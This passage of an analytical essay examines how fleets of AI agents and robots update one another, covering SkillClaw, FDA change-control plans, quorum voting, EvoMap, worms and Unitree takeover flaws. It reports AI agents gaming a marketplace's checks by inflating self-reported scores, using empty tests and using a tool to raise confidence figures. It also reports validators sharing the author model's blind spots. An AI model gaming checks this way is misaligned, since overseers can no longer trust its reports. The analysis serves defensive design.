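| 1,000 tasks each, higher score wins | about 0.8% | about 99% |

SkillClaw runs both versions on the same tasks, which should remove some of the noise, because a hard task is hard for both. But the nightly log suggests that plenty remained. On the third night there was no new search skill to test, so the validator reran the existing skills. They scored higher than before, the validator marked them "Accept", and the reported result rose from 30.00% to 34.55%. The same thing happened to the safety skills on the fourth night. That retest accounts for the category's whole gain, since the four safety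 edits the validator accepted over the first three nights left the score at 24.00%.

Ma and colleagues attribute the gain in search to successive improvements in skills, and the gain in safety to better handling of failed uploads and copies. But their own log is evidence that the second rise in search and the only rise in safety came from chance. The sixty tasks fall into six categories, an average of ten each, so a single task going from complete failure to complete success would raise a category's score by about ten points, more than the eight-point gain.

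Their results also could not have shown a decline, because the table seems to report the best score so far, which can never fall. Social interaction stays at exactly 60.34% for five days in a row, which is implausible for fresh measurements of a language model.

A smaller experiment gives better evidence that editing a skill can help. On three requests written for the experiment, one round of editing raised the average score from 30.4% to 72.5%. Most of the improvement came where the agent had lacked a fact about its surroundings. The score for saving a report rose from 28.3% to 100% once the skill included details such as where to put the file. The score for working out deadlines, which takes more judgement, rose only from 41.1% to 48.0%.

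Other systems also leave open whether skills get worse from one version to the next. Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution*, surveyed the field and found no benchmark that follows skills through several rounds of revision. Huawei's *MindMemOS* (2026), which also turns agents' recorded work into new versions of skills, reports a gain of 9.2 percentage points over the starting skill on a set of spreadsheet tasks. That comparison shows that the revised skill beat the first one, but not whether any version along the way was worse than the one before.

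### When the author and the validator share a model

Running more tests reduces the effect of luck but does not help if the validator cannot detect the mistake. A model that treats a missing reply as consent may write that assumption into a skill for arranging meetings. If the same model then judges the result, it will find a meeting in the calendar and record a success, however many times the test runs.

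Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues against StrongDM that testing is useful because the person who writes a program and the person who tests it bring different assumptions, and that this difference shrinks when the same kind of model does both jobs.

The size of the effect depends on how much the validator's mistakes overlap with the author's. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 updates contain a serious flaw. A validator that catches 90% of them lets 5 through. If it shares the author's model and therefore misses 60% of them, it lets 30 through. Nobody can do this calculation for SkillClaw, because Ma and colleagues don't report how often the validator was wrong. Ding and colleagues note that even papers introducing benchmarks sometimes fail to report how reliable their verifiers are.

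Using a different model as validator helps to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. An operator can measure this by giving both models the same flawed updates and counting the flaws that both miss. Even models from different companies may have learned the same bad habit from the same public code.

Supporters can also hide the tests from the author, as StrongDM tries to do. SkillClaw instead takes its validation tasks from the same day's sessions that the evolver has just studied, so a skill can pass by fitting those tasks closely and still fail on the next day's. Hidden tests become less reliable with repeated use, though. If each flawed version of a program has a 5% chance of passing, and the agents submit 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, assuming independent attempts. A loop that runs until the program passes the hidden scenarios has this problem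 unless somebody keeps writing new scenarios.

For some properties, an operator doesn't need to rely on a model's judgement. A laser can measure how far a robot travelled after the brake command, and unlike a reviewing model, it can't share training data with the model that wrote the braking code. Such tests are the strongest answer to the objection, but they exist only for properties that an instrument or a simple program can measure.

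Stanford Law School also doubts that setting the rules is enough to make someone responsible. If an access system fails because of an error that no human saw, the blame could fall on the engineers who designed the process, the company that supplied the model or the company that sold the product. A customer who asks about quality may hear that the satisfaction score was above the threshold, but no industry standard defines what score is high enough.

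### What makers of medical devices settle beforehand

In American medical regulation, the manufacturer proposes the threshold for what counts as sufficient, and a regulator reviews it. A manufacturer normally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For AI software that improves with new data, that could mean a new submission for every retraining. A December 2022 law allows the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The manufacturer may then make the changes in the plan without asking again.

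FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what the plan should contain:

- **A description of modifications** lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, how often, and whether they will be the same on every device. It also states whether software will install them automatically.
- **A modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It fixes the pass marks in advance.
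- **An impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

The recommendations are not legally binding, although the law behind them is. The FDA's 2025 version keeps the same three parts. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that this version covers all three of the agency's main routes to market.

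One of the agency's hypothetical examples is an intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The new model must reduce them significantly, and its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, must stay within a fixed margin of the original's. Suppose the original's sensitivity is 90% and the margin is 2 percentage points. If a test measures the new model's sensitivity at 89.5%, with a confidence interval from 88.6% to 90.4%, the model passes because the whole interval is above 88%. With fewer patients, the interval around 89.5% might run from 84% to 95%, and the model would fail. A small test therefore makes it harder for the new version to pass, whereas under SkillClaw's rule it makes a bad skill more likely to win by luck.

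The example also compares each new model with the original device, not the latest version, which prevents a series of small losses from adding up to a large one. If each update could lose 2 percentage points of sensitivity against its predecessor, ten updates could lower sensitivity from 90% to 70% without any of them failing.

The agency's other examples, also invented, show where a plan stops.

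| Software | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity inside the margin | A claim to predict instability before it starts |
| Analysis of skin lesions | More smartphones whose cameras meet the stated minimum | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients to use themselves |
| Ventilator settings | Retraining for one group of patients, with the promised tests | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
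| Feeding-tube X-rays | Better detection of misplaced tubes | Detection of a collapsed lung |

The ventilator row shows that the plan covers the method as well as the change. The manufacturer had permission for the retraining but could not test it as promised, so the permission lapsed. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission too, so a manufacturer cannot use the plan to widen its own limits. Departing from the plan generally makes the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it.

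These plans are only a partial precedent for approval by machines. The regulator no longer has to approve each update, but the manufacturer must still review and approve design changes under its own quality system. The FDA is willing to consider updates that software installs automatically, but it regards them as more complex and suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for them.

### A plan for a robot fleet

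For the 200 warehouse robots that each propose a repair a day, such a plan could allow changes to routes, camera exposure and the angles from which a robot approaches a shelf, each within a set range. It would exclude changes to the brakes and the speed limit. It would also exclude changes to the program that checks updates, the logs and the plan itself, because a robot that can change any of these three can escape the other rules. The plan would specify the fault rate at which the fleet returns to the previous version.

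Strict pass marks require many tests. If a robot completes $n$ independent test runs without a collision, the 95% upper limit on its collision rate is about $3/n$. After 3,000 clean runs, the operator can claim only that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. To claim a rate below 1 in 100,000, the operator would need 300,000 clean runs for each new version. That is feasible only in simulation, where the result depends on how closely the simulator resembles the warehouse.

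It's also hard to confine an update's effects to one part of the software. The plan may allow new camera settings and forbid changes to the braking code. If the new settings make objects look farther away than they are, the robot will brake late even though that code hasn't changed. So the plan has to limit what an update may alter and also require tests of the whole robot, including the functions the update isn't supposed to affect.

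The drones out of contact are the hardest case. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can name beforehand, but the drones may need a repair that nobody foresaw. A plan for such repairs would have to leave their content open and judge only the result. The drones would need to carry the tests and the computing power to run them, and the tests would have to cover situations that the people who wrote them had not imagined. Machine approval works best for frequent, similar changes, where people can learn from early mistakes and tighten the rules.

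### Proofs in place of tests

A mathematical proof can cover every case of a program's behaviour, which tests only sample. George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes how a computer can safely run a program from a sender it doesn't trust. The receiver publishes a safety policy, formal rules that any program must obey. The sender writes the program and a proof that it obeys those rules. The receiver works out what needs proving from the program it received, and a small checker confirms that the proof establishes exactly that.

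Suppose a robot stores eight speed settings, numbered 0 to 7, and the policy forbids a program to read outside that list. A peer sends a program that reads setting $i$ only after checking that $i$ is at least 0 and less than 8. The receiver derives this condition:

$$\text{for every whole number } i:\quad (0 \le i \ \text{and}\ i < 8) \;\Rightarrow\; 0 \le i \le 7$$

The condition that the receiving robot derives from the program is true and easy to prove. If someone changes the 8 in the program to a 9 on the way, the robot derives a different condition, which is false for $i = 8$. No valid proof of it exists, so the robot refuses the program.

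Finding a proof can take great effort, but checking one is mechanical. This suits a fleet in which AI agents write the updates. Because a bad proof fails the check, the sender can use any method to find a proof, including a language model that is often wrong. The receiver has to trust the people who wrote the policy, the program that derives the condition to be proved, and its own checker. It doesn't need a key from the sender, so an attacker can't get an update accepted by stealing one.

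The method does not replace signatures altogether. A hostile drone could send a program that follows every rule in the safety policy but keeps the team circling over an empty field. An operator who also cares about the mission would still want to control who may send updates.

Engineers can prove that a program has a property if they can state that property exactly in terms of the program. For example, they can prove that a robot's program never requests a speed above 1.5 metres per second, finishes each calculation in time, and never writes to the memory where the logs are. They can also prove that the robot sends a brake command whenever its detector reports a person within two metres, but they cannot prove in the same way that the detector will report every person. That depends on camera images and model weights, and nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels contain a person.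 The robot's stopping distance also depends on the floor, so a proof that assumes a dry floor does not apply when the floor is wet.

Written instructions are even harder to prove safe, and Metere calls machine-checked proof for skills aspirational. An operator can partly avoid this problem by placing a small proven program between the model and the motors. The program can cap speed commands at 1.5 metres per second whatever the model outputs, and peers can update the model without changing that cap. But the staff may also want robots that don't startle them at corners. No one can write that requirement as a formula, so the operator has to ask the staff whether an update meets it.

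## The case for letting the fleet decide by agreement

A fleet that relies on one validator is only as safe as that validator. In Alibaba's SkillClaw, for example, one model's verdict decides which skills every agent loads the next day. If that model has a blind spot, or an attacker takes it over, bad skills can reach the whole fleet. Supporters of collective decisions want units to check each update separately and install it only after enough of them endorse it. An attacker would then have to corrupt many units instead of one validator.

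Supporters are also thinking of units that no operator can reach. Varadharajan (2022), in *Communication, Coordination and Organization of Practical Robot Swarms*, gives the examples of space exploration and emergency response in places without a network, where it may be impossible to set up the equipment that central updates need. Robots there still have to adapt when conditions change, and supporters would rather have the group decide how than whichever robot happens to propose a change.

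### A swarm that changes its program in flight

In 2018 Varadharajan and three colleagues published a set of tools for spreading new behaviour through a swarm, a group of robots that coordinate without a central controller. Every robot runs the same script, and an update goes through these steps:

1. A new version starts on one robot, or on a ground computer with access to the swarm's network, when its local copy of the script changes.
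2. That machine runs two tests, one of the script's start-up and one of the control step that the robot repeats throughout the mission.
3. It makes a patch that contains only the differences between the old and new versions, encrypts it and sends it to its neighbours, which pass it on.
4. Each robot that receives the patch decrypts it, runs the same two tests for itself, applies the patch and waits in a safe state, such as hovering.
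5. Once every robot is waiting, they all switch to the new version and carry on.

If the tests fail, the robot requests the patch again from its neighbours. If the tests fail a second time, or the new copy takes too long to arrive, the whole swarm goes back to the previous version.

The agreement happens in the last step. MIST Lab's *OTA Updates for Robotic Swarms*, a supplement from the laboratory that built the tools, describes the mechanism, which is called a "barrier". Each robot adds an entry to a shared table when it is ready, and the robots move on when the number of entries equals the number of robots. They agree on which version to run and when to switch to it, but they do not vote on whether the new behaviour is an improvement. The laboratory is concerned that a swarm running two versions could behave unpredictably. If half the drones in a formation keep five metres apart and the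 other half keep two, they may get in each other's way even though both versions work.

Each robot has a veto, since repeated test failures on one robot cancel the update for all. But the tests, as the paper describes them, show only that the script runs. A script that starts cleanly and then takes the drones to the wrong field could pass on every drone. Identical robots that run the same test on the same script will also tend to get the same result, so four passes may provide little more evidence than one. Tests are more informative in a mixed swarm, because a script too demanding for one type of onboard computer will fail on robots with that computer.

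The field team was mixed in this way, with three DJI Matrice 100 quadcopters carrying Nvidia computers and one 3DR Solo carrying a Raspberry Pi. Over thirty repetitions, the four took between 10 and 100 seconds on average to install patches of 1 to 6 kilobytes. Distance slowed the updates, which took tens of seconds when the drones were less than 10 metres apart and up to 280 seconds when they were farther apart. Before the group had these tools, a small adjustment to four drones could take ten minutes, because someone had to bring them back, connect to each one and send them out again.

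Varadharajan and colleagues also ran 4,320 simulations with up to 1,000 robots. When no messages were lost and the robots had many paths between them, even the largest swarm finished in tens of seconds. The time grew steeply with message loss, and a swarm in a line, where each robot could reach only two neighbours, took up to several minutes. The simulated robots stood still, so the simulations left out much of what makes radio contact difficult in a real swarm.

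*ROS and Buzz* (St-Onge, Varadharajan and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper from the same laboratory, gives some evidence about poor radio links. It used a barrier to make robots wait for one another after take-off. Six simulated drones always reached agreement, even when 90% of messages were lost. Outdoors, in teams of five or six, the first robot took more than 150 seconds to reach its place in the formation because it had to wait for the whole fleet to take off and pass the barrier. These experiments and the update trials measured whether and how fast robots agree, but none of them tested a harmful update.

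The protection against attackers is aimed at outsiders. MIST Lab argues that someone who intercepts the radio traffic could not insert a patch without the previous version of the script, which the decryption requires. But every robot in the swarm carries that version, so an attacker who captures one robot has it too.

Varadharajan's thesis describes two uses for the tools. An operator can send patches from a ground station, or more capable "guide" robots can change the behaviour of simpler "workers". Varadharajan thinks human operators will remain indispensable for the foreseeable future, because the technology has gaps and the public will come to trust decentralised systems only gradually. In the same passage, however, Varadharajan concedes that large fleets will eventually become too large for a human supervisor to follow.

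### How many units have to agree

Because the swarm waits for every robot, one broken robot can hold up or cancel an update for all the others. Waiting for fewer endorsements would fix this, but a faulty unit could then split the fleet by sending different messages to different units.

Suppose drones A, B and C have to choose between versions 4 and 5, and two endorsements are enough. A prefers version 5, B prefers version 4, and C is faulty. C endorses version 5 in its message to A and version 4 in its message to B. A counts two endorsements for version 5 and installs it, while B counts two for version 4 and keeps it.

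With four drones and a threshold of three endorsements, the fleet cannot approve two different versions of an update, provided at most one drone is faulty. Any two groups of three out of the four drones share at least two drones. At least one of those two is not faulty, and it will not endorse both versions.

The same reasoning works for any number of units. Let $n$ be the number of units and $f$ the largest number that may be faulty. Faulty units may stay silent, so the others can't afford to wait for more than $n - f$ endorsements. Two groups of that size have at least

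$$2(n-f) - n = n - 2f$$

units in common. For at least one of these to be sound, the overlap has to be larger than $f$:

$$n - 2f \ge f + 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge 3f + 1$$

| Faulty units the fleet can tolerate | Units needed | Endorsements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 |
| 33 | 100 | 67 |

This is the standard result for fleets with no known limit on how late messages may arrive, where nobody can tell a silent unit from a slow one. Fewer units are enough under stricter conditions, for example if every message is signed and arrives within a guaranteed time.

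The four quadcopters in the field tests would have been just enough to tolerate one faulty drone under a protocol of this kind. The barrier is simpler and assumes every robot behaves correctly. In the code that St-Onge and colleagues published, the first robot to count enough entries writes a "done" mark in the shared table, and any robot that finds the mark moves on without counting. This helps when messages get lost, but the code doesn't check who wrote the mark, so one faulty robot could release the whole team early.

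The bound also assumes that the fleet's membership is known. An attacker who can enrol unlimited units can outnumber the honest ones, and no voting threshold protects against this. Somebody therefore has to decide beforehand which units may vote and give each one a key, so collective decisions still depend on whoever controls membership.

### When voters make the same mistake

In the quorum arithmetic, a unit is faulty only if it departs from the procedure, so a drone that follows the procedure but misjudges the update counts as sound. To find out whether a vote improves judgement, we need to know how often the voters are wrong and whether they are wrong at the same time.

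Take seven voters who each misjudge 10% of updates, independently of one another. A wrong majority needs at least four mistakes on the same update:

$$P(\text{wrong majority}) = \sum_{k=4}^{7} \binom{7}{k} (0.1)^k (0.9)^{7-k} \approx 0.0027$$

If seven units each misjudge an update 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 0.27% of the time. If all seven always err together, the vote is wrong 10% of the time and six of the voters add nothing. Copies of one model may come close to always erring together when they read the same update with the same instructions.

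Most fleets would fall in between. The third column of the next table is for a hypothetical fleet in which something misleads every voter at once on 5% of updates. On the rest, the voters err independently, just often enough that each is wrong on 10% of all updates.

| Voters | Wrong majority, independent errors | Wrong majority, half of each voter's errors shared | Wrong majority, all errors shared |
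|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% | 10% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 5.0% | 10% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 5.0% | 10% |

When voters share half their errors, going from seven voters to fifteen barely improves the vote, because some updates still mislead every voter. Replacing one of the seven with a different model would not fix this either, because the other six would still outvote it. A fleet of seven needs at least four voters that these updates do not mislead, such as different models or physical measurements, to outvote the rest, and those four must not share another weakness.

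On EvoMap, a network where AI agents publish fixes for other agents to adopt, an "AI Council" of five to nine agents already votes on the merits of proposed projects and reviews code. Reputation determines 60% of the seats, and the rest are partly random to add diversity. Human administrators keep an emergency veto. EvoMap's description of the council does not mention requiring members to run different models, so they could all be running the same one.

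### A marketplace of fixes

The council does not decide on the ordinary fixes that agents exchange on EvoMap. For those, the network combines a score with votes and records of use. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behind EvoMap*, describe the three parts of a published asset:

- **A Gene** is a general strategy for one kind of problem. It states when to use the strategy, what the agent must leave alone and which tests the result has to pass.
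- **A Capsule** is a concrete fix for one situation. It contains the fix itself, the error message or other sign that should trigger it, and data about how well it has worked.
- **An EvolutionEvent** is the audit record. It notes what the agent changed and which Gene guided the change.

Suppose a program freezes whenever a server responds slowly. The Gene contains instructions for the agent to look for places where the program stops to wait, leave the project's version history untouched, and run the project's tests. The Capsule contains the rewritten lines. If another agent encounters the same error, it can fetch the Capsule instead of working out the fix again.

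An agent sends its asset to the Hub, EvoMap's central server. The Hub rejects near-copies of existing assets and gives the others a score, the GDI:

$$\text{GDI} = 0.35\,I + 0.30\,U + 0.20\,S + 0.15\,F$$

$I$ stands for intrinsic quality, $U$ for use by other agents, $S$ for social signals such as votes, and $F$ for freshness. The result ranges from 0 to 100. An asset that reaches 25 can be promoted, which makes it visible to other agents. EvoMap's *Evolution Mechanism* adds further conditions, including an intrinsic score of at least 0.4 out of 1 and no majority of failed validations.

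EvoMap presents this as natural selection, in which agents produce variations and good ones spread because other agents reuse them. It says the review score is only the first filter, in answer to the objection that its review standards might be biased. If agents widely reuse a good Capsule with a low score, it says, the Capsule's actual performance will override that score.

A new asset can clear the threshold before any other agent has used it or voted on it, even though half the weight in the formula goes to what other agents do. An asset with an intrinsic score of 0.4 and full marks for freshness gets 14 points for quality and 15 for freshness, and the total of 29 is enough to pass.

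### How the marketplace worked in practice

Ye and colleagues collected EvoMap's public data from 11 February to 30 March 2026. The snapshot contains 799,389 Genes, 792,481 Capsules and 128,054 agents. Other agents had never called 98% of the assets. Of the Capsules that agents did call, 97% were successfully reused. EvoMap had released its client program only on 1 February, so agents had had little time to find many of the assets. The Hub had still promoted 75% of all the assets, so it approved most of those without any evidence from use.

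| Part of the score | Weight | What the study found |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic quality | 0.35 | The publishing agent reports five of the six measures itself |
| Use | 0.30 | 99% of assets score below 0.1 out of 1 |
| Social signals | 0.20 | 99% of assets have no votes |
| Freshness | 0.15 | 73% of assets are less than 30 days old, so most score alike |

So only the intrinsic score separates one asset from another. The agent reports some of the score's measures itself, including its confidence in the fix, its run of successes and the number of lines it changed. The Hub can't check the number of lines, because agents don't have to upload their change history.

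Ye and colleagues tested how easily an agent could exploit this. They registered new agents and published summaries of academic papers as if they were Capsules, with invented self-reported figures. These assets averaged 38.6 points with typical figures and 40.2 with the most favourable ones. The researchers stress that the better figures lifted an asset from the 65th to the 75th percentile of promoted Capsules, but that is a gain of only 1.6 points. It is more worrying that, even with typical figures, text that repaired nothing scored higher than about two thirds of the promoted Capsules.

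Publishers can also use *evomap bundle improve*, a tool from the public agent-skill directory ClawHub, to set an asset's confidence to at least 0.9 and its run of successes to at least 2, because promotion depends on both figures.

Ye and colleagues also found that 66.0% of Genes had no test commands and another 18.2% had only trivial ones, such as a command that prints "ok". They identified the less obvious trivial tests by running tests in an empty environment without the fix, since a test that passes there isn't checking the fix. The two groups add up to the study's headline figure of 84%, which its abstract describes as approved assets that used empty tests. However, the figure counts Genes, and most of those had no test at all. At most, the remaining 15.8% had real tests, because a test can need the fix in order to run and still check it badly.

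The credits that agents earn help explain the large number of assets. An agent gets 20 credits when the Hub promotes its asset, and 2 credits each time another agent calls one of its assets that has a score between 21 and 40. Ten such calls earn as much as one promotion, and publishing another asset is easier than writing one that other agents will call ten times. The top 10% of agents accounted for 82.1% of promoted assets.

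Use by other agents is also a weaker endorsement than it looks, because agents see what others have used. Among similar assets, calls tended to concentrate on whichever one agents had called first. The researchers point out that older assets have had longer to collect calls, which explains part of this pattern. Still, if a hundred agents fetch a fix because it ranks highly, and it ranks highly because agents fetch it, their agreement is closer to one judgement than to a hundred independent ones.

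The snapshot contained only 95 EvolutionEvents, about one for every 8,300 Capsules. Ye and colleagues don't explain why there were so few. Publishing an event may be optional. ClawHub's tool lists it that way, and EvoMap's client keeps its own copy on the agent's machine. The study's data format also has a separate field for events attached to other assets, so the 95 may be only the ones the Hub lists separately.

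### Repairs, and what EvoMap does now

Ye and colleagues suggest two fixes: checking the reported changes against Git, the system most programmers use to record versions of their code, and actually running the tests that come with an asset. They do not report trying either.

EvoMap does not seem to have replied to the study, but its client now includes something like the second repair. According to EvoMap's *Evolver* (2026), every client connected to the Hub also acts as a validator unless its owner switches this off. The client fetches a few assets at a time, runs the author's test commands in a sandbox (a closed-off environment) and reports the result. It's unclear whether clients already did this during the weeks the study covers.

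Rerunning tests catches an author who falsely claims that they passed. It does not catch an empty test, which passes on every machine. EvoMap also rewards validators that "join consensus" with credits and reputation. If that means siding with the majority, a validator that notices a problem the others have missed could lose those rewards by reporting it.

EvoMap still relies on a person to check assets from outside. The client imports them into a separate area, and an operator must confirm having verified them before they enter the agent's own store. The client also rejects Genes with unsafe test commands and never overwrites an existing Gene.

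### What a team out of contact could settle by itself

Suppose seven drones have lost radio contact with their operator, and one of them writes a repair to the program that keeps them at a safe height. The repair is installed if five drones endorse it. Each drone can hash the repair and compare the result with the others' to confirm that they all have the same version. EvoMap's *genome evolution* calls assets with hash-based identifiers "tamper-proof" for this reason. If the voting protocol is sound, one or two faulty drones cannot get the repair installed on their own or leave the team running different versions. No single drone has decided for the rest, as supporters of agreement wanted.

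How good the repair is depends on how the drones tested it. Suppose six of them measure height by air pressure and the seventh uses a laser. When a change in the weather lowers the air pressure, the six overestimate their height. They test the repair, measure an acceptable height and vote for it. The drone with the laser detects that the repair brings it too close to the ground and votes against it, but the team installs the repair by six votes to one. Under the Montréal swarm's rule, which requires every robot to pass the test, that one drone could have stopped it.

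## The case for giving units no means of changing one another

The six drones outvoted the seventh, but the vote was needed only because every drone had software for accepting code from the others. Without that software, the bad repair would have stayed on the drone that wrote it. Advocates of separation want to remove such software because they believe any path by which one unit can change another will eventually carry a fault or an attacker's code, whatever its purpose. They want updates to come only from a release system that engineers run and no unit can write to. A robot could report a fault to the engineers and receive a repair from them, but it could never install anything on another robot.

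One reason to give units no means of changing one another is that it leaves fewer paths for an update to take. In a fleet of $n$ units where each can update every other, there are $n(n-1)$ paths. With a release system there are $n$, one to each unit. For 200 warehouse robots, that is 200 paths instead of 39,800. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit, because all 200 paths start at the release system and a fault there reaches every robot.

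### Useful programs that crashed a building

Some of the best evidence comes from programs with no attacker behind them. Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs Early Experience with a Distributed Computation*, describe an experiment at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. The centre had over 100 computers, called Altos, on a local network, and many of them ran nothing but a memory test at night. A "worm" was a program that ran on several of these machines at once. Each machine ran a copy called a segment, and a segment recruited another machine as follows:

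1. It sent an enquiry to one machine after another until an idle one answered.
2. It requested that the idle machine restart over the network and load its program from the segment.
3. The new machine received a copy of the worm and ran some start-up code to set details such as its own network number.
4. From then on, all the segments exchanged status reports. If one fell silent, the others presumed it dead and gave one machine the job of finding a replacement.

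One of the worms placed wake-up calls by telephone, another computed the frames of an animation in parallel, and a third tested network connections between as many as 120 machines. As a precaution, Shoch and Hupp gave no worm the software needed to write to a local disk or the ability to take a machine away from a program already running on it.

One night the researchers left a small worm running as a test, and in the morning they found that dozens of machines had crashed. When somebody restarted the memory test on one of them, the worm found the machine idle, loaded its program and crashed it again. Some of the Altos were in locked rooms, so nobody could switch them off. The researchers had built in an emergency stop, a message that made every worm quit, and they sent it from a separate control program. The worm stopped, but about 100 machines around the building had crashed.

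They suspected that one copy had been corrupted as it moved between machines, so its start-up code no longer ran properly. If so, the design made the damage worse, because each segment passed on the copy it was running. A release system would have sent the original every time. The incident therefore supports separation, although a hash check by the receiving machine would also have caught a corrupted copy.

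The worms could also grow when nothing was wrong with the program. Suppose a worm should have $k$ segments, and a broken cable divides the network into $p$ parts with at least one segment in each. Every part concludes that the missing segments have died and builds itself back up to $k$. After someone repairs the cable, the network has

$$p \times k$$

segments instead of $k$. A worm of four segments that was split three ways would come back as twelve.

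Shoch and Hupp responded by adding more error checks and a "worm watcher" that monitored the network and could shrink a worm or shut it down. After the early tests, the worms ran flawlessly until someone stopped them, in one case for over a month. That counts against a blanket ban, since a system in which machines loaded programs from one another became reliable. But every worm had a built-in emergency stop that people could trigger from a separate program, and the watcher ran independently of the worms. An operator who gives units the power to update one another would need both safeguards.

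### Twelve objections to a helpful virus

In 1994 Bontchev, in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*, collected reasons for rejecting even well-meant viruses. Bontchev had asked the members of an online forum about viruses for every reason they could think of, and sorted the answers under twelve headings. Five of them apply directly to AI units that update one another:

- **Control.** The author cannot predict which machines the program will reach, so nobody can test it on all of them beforehand.
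- **Bugs.** If the author finds a mistake later, somebody has to track down every copy and replace it.
- **Misuse.** An attacker can add harmful code to a useful virus, and the virus then delivers it.
- **Recognition.** Security software that watches for modified files raises an alarm at good changes as well as bad ones, and a false alarm can cost as much to investigate as a real infection.
- **Effectiveness.** A program that does not copy itself could do the same job without the added risk.

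The objection about effectiveness matters most, because engineers might solve the problems the others describe. If a release system can deliver the same repair to the same robots, it is hard to justify even a small risk from letting the robots update one another.

Asking the user for permission first is only a partial remedy, because waiting for an answer can itself cause harm. Bontchev gives the example of a hospital computer that controls life-critical equipment. If a virus stops a program to ask for permission to modify it, and no operator is nearby to answer, the delay could kill a patient.

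Bontchev nevertheless thought that acceptable self-copying programs were possible. In his scheme, a company publishes a signed program, and administrators post a signed invitation if they want it. The nearest distribution site then sends the program, whose identity must be verified on arrival. The program installs nothing without an invitation, must not modify other programs, and must stop if the administrator orders it to. His most successful example was antivirus software that checked each office computer at login and offered it the latest version from a server.

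Most advocates of separation could accept that antivirus software, because it comes from a single source that the network's owner controls. They would object to an optional part of the scheme, in which an installed copy passes the program on to nearby sites. Bontchev also overstates the case against the Xerox worms when he writes that the crashes forced the researchers to stop, since the researchers themselves describe later runs that were stable.

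### The right repair, delivered uninvited

In August 2003 a worm named Blaster spread through a flaw in Windows. A week later a second worm, Welchia, began repairing infected computers without authorisation. According to Internet News' *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*, it deleted Blaster, tried to download and install Microsoft's patch, and restarted the machine.

Internet News attributed the resulting congestion to the messages that Welchia sent out to find active machines. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* blamed the downloads, which could bring down a large company's network when too many computers fetched the patch at once. Both explanations could be true, since each computer sent the messages and downloaded the patch. A later blog post by Smarter MSP reports that the traffic shut down the US Navy's unclassified network, which Blaster had not infected, and forced Air Canada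 to check in passengers by hand. The post gets the worm's name wrong, so these details need a better source.

Removing Welchia was slow. In *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath*, a message to other network operators, Van Dussen (2004) estimated that people had cleaned only 20–30% of the infected machines by January 2004. The rest apparently lost the worm when they restarted in the new year, because its author had given it an expiry date. This is one person's estimate, but it illustrates the objection about bugs, since the expiry date set in advance removed the worm from more machines than administrators did.

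The patch was sound and came from Microsoft, so a check of its contents would have found nothing wrong. The harm came from how Welchia spread. The comparison with a fleet is limited, because Welchia's author broke into other people's computers and could not coordinate the downloads, whereas an operator who owns all 200 robots can let ten update at a time.

### Robots that can take over other robots

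Unitree, a Chinese company, sells four-legged and humanoid robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up a robot's Wi-Fi. The flaw affected four models and could give an attacker within Bluetooth range complete control of a robot. The researchers warned that an infected robot could look for other Unitree robots nearby and take them over without human help. Makris added that an attacker could secretly disable a robot's firmware updates.

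The published demonstration only made a robot restart. This shows that an outsider could run commands on the robot, but the spread from robot to robot and the blocked firmware were predictions. GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a public record of the flaw, lists it as not automatable, which is hard to reconcile with a robot that spreads the attack unaided.

The prediction about firmware is the more serious of the two for advocates of separation, who rely on the release system to repair a damaged fleet. If a neighbouring robot can switch off the installer, the engineers may have no way to deliver a good repair. Even a fleet with an excellent release system would therefore have to close the Bluetooth path.

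Unitree announced in September 2025 that it had completed most of the fixes. A researcher, Olivier Laflamme, then spent about three months on the company's G1 humanoid and found another way to take full control of it over Bluetooth. Paganini (2026) reports in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that a compromised G1 can use the same attack on other G1s in range. Laflamme tried this with two robots in one room, which gives the idea of robot-to-robot attack some practical support but does not show whether an attack would spread through a warehouse with dozens of robots. He also lists what an attacker with full control could do next, such as replacing the robot's AI models or disabling collision detection on a machine that weighs about 40 kilograms, but he does not report having done these things to a fleet.

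Unitree dealt with one part of the problem on its own servers, which now check that a user owns a robot before releasing that robot's key. The flaws in the robots themselves are harder to fix. As of 28 August, The Hacker News could not confirm that any firmware version repairs them (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026).

Unitree's ordinary update route also had a weakness. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that an unauthorised person could alter the company's firmware updates and the robots would still accept them. The flaw appeared to affect every current Unitree product in February 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's version of the entry, adds that there was no publicly documented way to introduce such an update without the owner's knowledge. Closing the paths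 between robots does not help much if they still accept altered updates through the ordinary route.

### A page to fetch and follow

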